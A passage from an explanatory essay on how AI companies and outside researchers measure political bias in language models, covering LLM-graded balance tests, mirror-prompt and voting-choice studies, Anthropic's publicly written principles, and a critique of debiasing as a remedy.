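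### The laboratories' tests of political balance

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political balance in which a language model does most of the grading. Each company wrote its own standards.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, two mildly slanted ones and two emotionally charged ones, from liberal and conservative points of view. A GPT-5 model grades the answers for five faults:

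- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for the older models GPT-4o and o3 were 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did.

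OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's ordinary answers showed political bias. This is reassuring about typical use, but the percentage is of all answers, including recipes and computer code. If 1% of answers concerned politics, up to 1% of those could be biased under the same estimate.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite sides of 150 topics, mostly in American politics. In one pair, the requests are for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and an essay defending Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses in each pair were equally helpful and detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

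A model can score high by writing equally one-sided essays for both sides, so a high score does not mean that each response is balanced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its responses. Users who ask for an essay may want a one-sided one, but Stray's norm requires each answer to include everyone.

To check the grading, Anthropic had other models grade some of the same responses. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Consistency is useful, but two models could share a mistake or interpret the standard differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded neutral and helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

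On October 14, 2026, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run news site, did not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error in the pages it checked. The site ran 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. These results are consistent with Anthropic's score but support it only weakly, because a model with a true rate of about 90% could also pass all 36.

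### Outside tests with other standards

Models appear less balanced in tests that define balance differently. KTRH's *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026) reports that The Washington Post tested leading models on contentious political questions and found that they consistently favoured left-leaning arguments.

In another test, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections, telling them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, which it said does not reflect what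 people see in ChatGPT.

The objection is reasonable, and the question also ruled out the answer that both companies would consider neutral. But the result shows that a model can have a strong lean that appears only when a user insists on a choice. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether the norm covers what a model does by default or what it would do when pressed to choose.

*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study led by Chalmers University of Technology in which six models wrote about 148,000 texts on 107 issues. The researchers compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's political parties. Most models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no single party. Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender, although an earlier version had done well on Anthropic's test of paired requests. The centre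 is also a local norm, so a model in the middle of Swedish politics might look left-wing in Texas.

### Principles written by the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write principles for a language model. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online tool for proposing statements and voting on other people's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

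The organisers favoured statements supported across the groups that Polis identified from voting patterns. Polis scores a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it. A statement with 90% support in both of two groups scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while one with 100% and 50% scores only 0.50. Of the four answers above, B would score highest, at 0.70 × 0.55, or about 0.39.

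The resulting principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each set. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on a test covering nine kinds of group. The experiment gives some evidence that public input need not make a model less capable or more biased.

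The organisers still made many of the decisions. They chose the participants, removed some statements, combined similar ones and rewrote the rest as instructions for training. The voting score protects only groups whose votes differ enough for Polis to detect them, so a minority that votes like everyone else on most statements can be outvoted on the few that matter most to it. Anthropic also decided how to use the results. It later added a principle on disability rights to the rules for its Claude 3 models, but did not give the public control of those rules.

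### Who people think should decide

Surveys about social media give a rough idea of whom people trust with such choices. In a 2020 survey by Gallup and the Knight Foundation, more than 80% of Americans had little or no trust in social media companies to decide what people could post. But when asked to choose between the companies and the government, 55% chose the companies and 44% the government. People may feel differently about AI, and the answers might change with the party in power.

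Researchers can also ask people to judge a model's answers. Andrew Hall and two colleagues found that users overwhelmingly perceived several popular models as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the instructions made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. Hall suggests that companies could adjust their models to such perceptions. This would give users some influence, but people can distrust an answer because it is biased or because it is accurate but unwelcome.

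Matching a model to public opinion is a different goal. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a tool that compares models' answers with opinion polls. Its creators found that certain models often expressed the dominant view of some groups and under-represented others. Like geo-alignment, matching the polls would make a model repeat the public's prejudices. Under Stray's rule, the model would instead mention a contested view without adopting it.

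Asking the public to choose a fairness measure is harder still. Balayn and Gürses cite several studies in which people from different backgrounds understood the measures differently and disagreed about which should take priority. They doubt that consistent agreement is possible unless a public authority makes an informed choice, and they ask how it could do so democratically.

### Power stays with the provider

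Balayn and Gürses, whose report does not represent EDRi's official position, object more broadly to technical remedies. They argue that debiasing gives companies, rather than lawmakers, "the discretion to decide what counts as discrimination". Companies that dominate the AI market could then end up deciding political disputes about inequality.

Most of the remedies above are open to this objection. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own definitions of balance and used their own models as the main graders. A user can drop only the concepts that a developer has labelled, and Anthropic applied the public's principles to Claude only where it wanted to. People who download a model's weights have more freedom because they can alter the model themselves, but few have the skill or equipment.

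Balayn and Gürses also object that debiasing draws attention away from whether anyone should use a system at all. If an employer's program ranks applicants by their resemblance to past hires, making the ranking equally accurate for men and women would not help a good applicant with an unusual career. Fairness measures based on past data won't detect this problem if the data contain nobody like that applicant.

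They accept debiasing for narrow uses but want policymakers to stop presenting it as the main answer to discrimination. They recommend independent audits and legal ways for people to challenge harmful systems and have them banned.

Moving decisions from companies to governments carries its own risk, as the American dispute over "ideological dogma" and China's political rules show. Balayn and Gürses propose that affected people should be able to trigger an independent audit, which partly avoids this risk. A Dalit applicant could demand a test for caste bias that neither the developer nor a ministry had thought to run, without gaining any power to decide what the program may tell other people.
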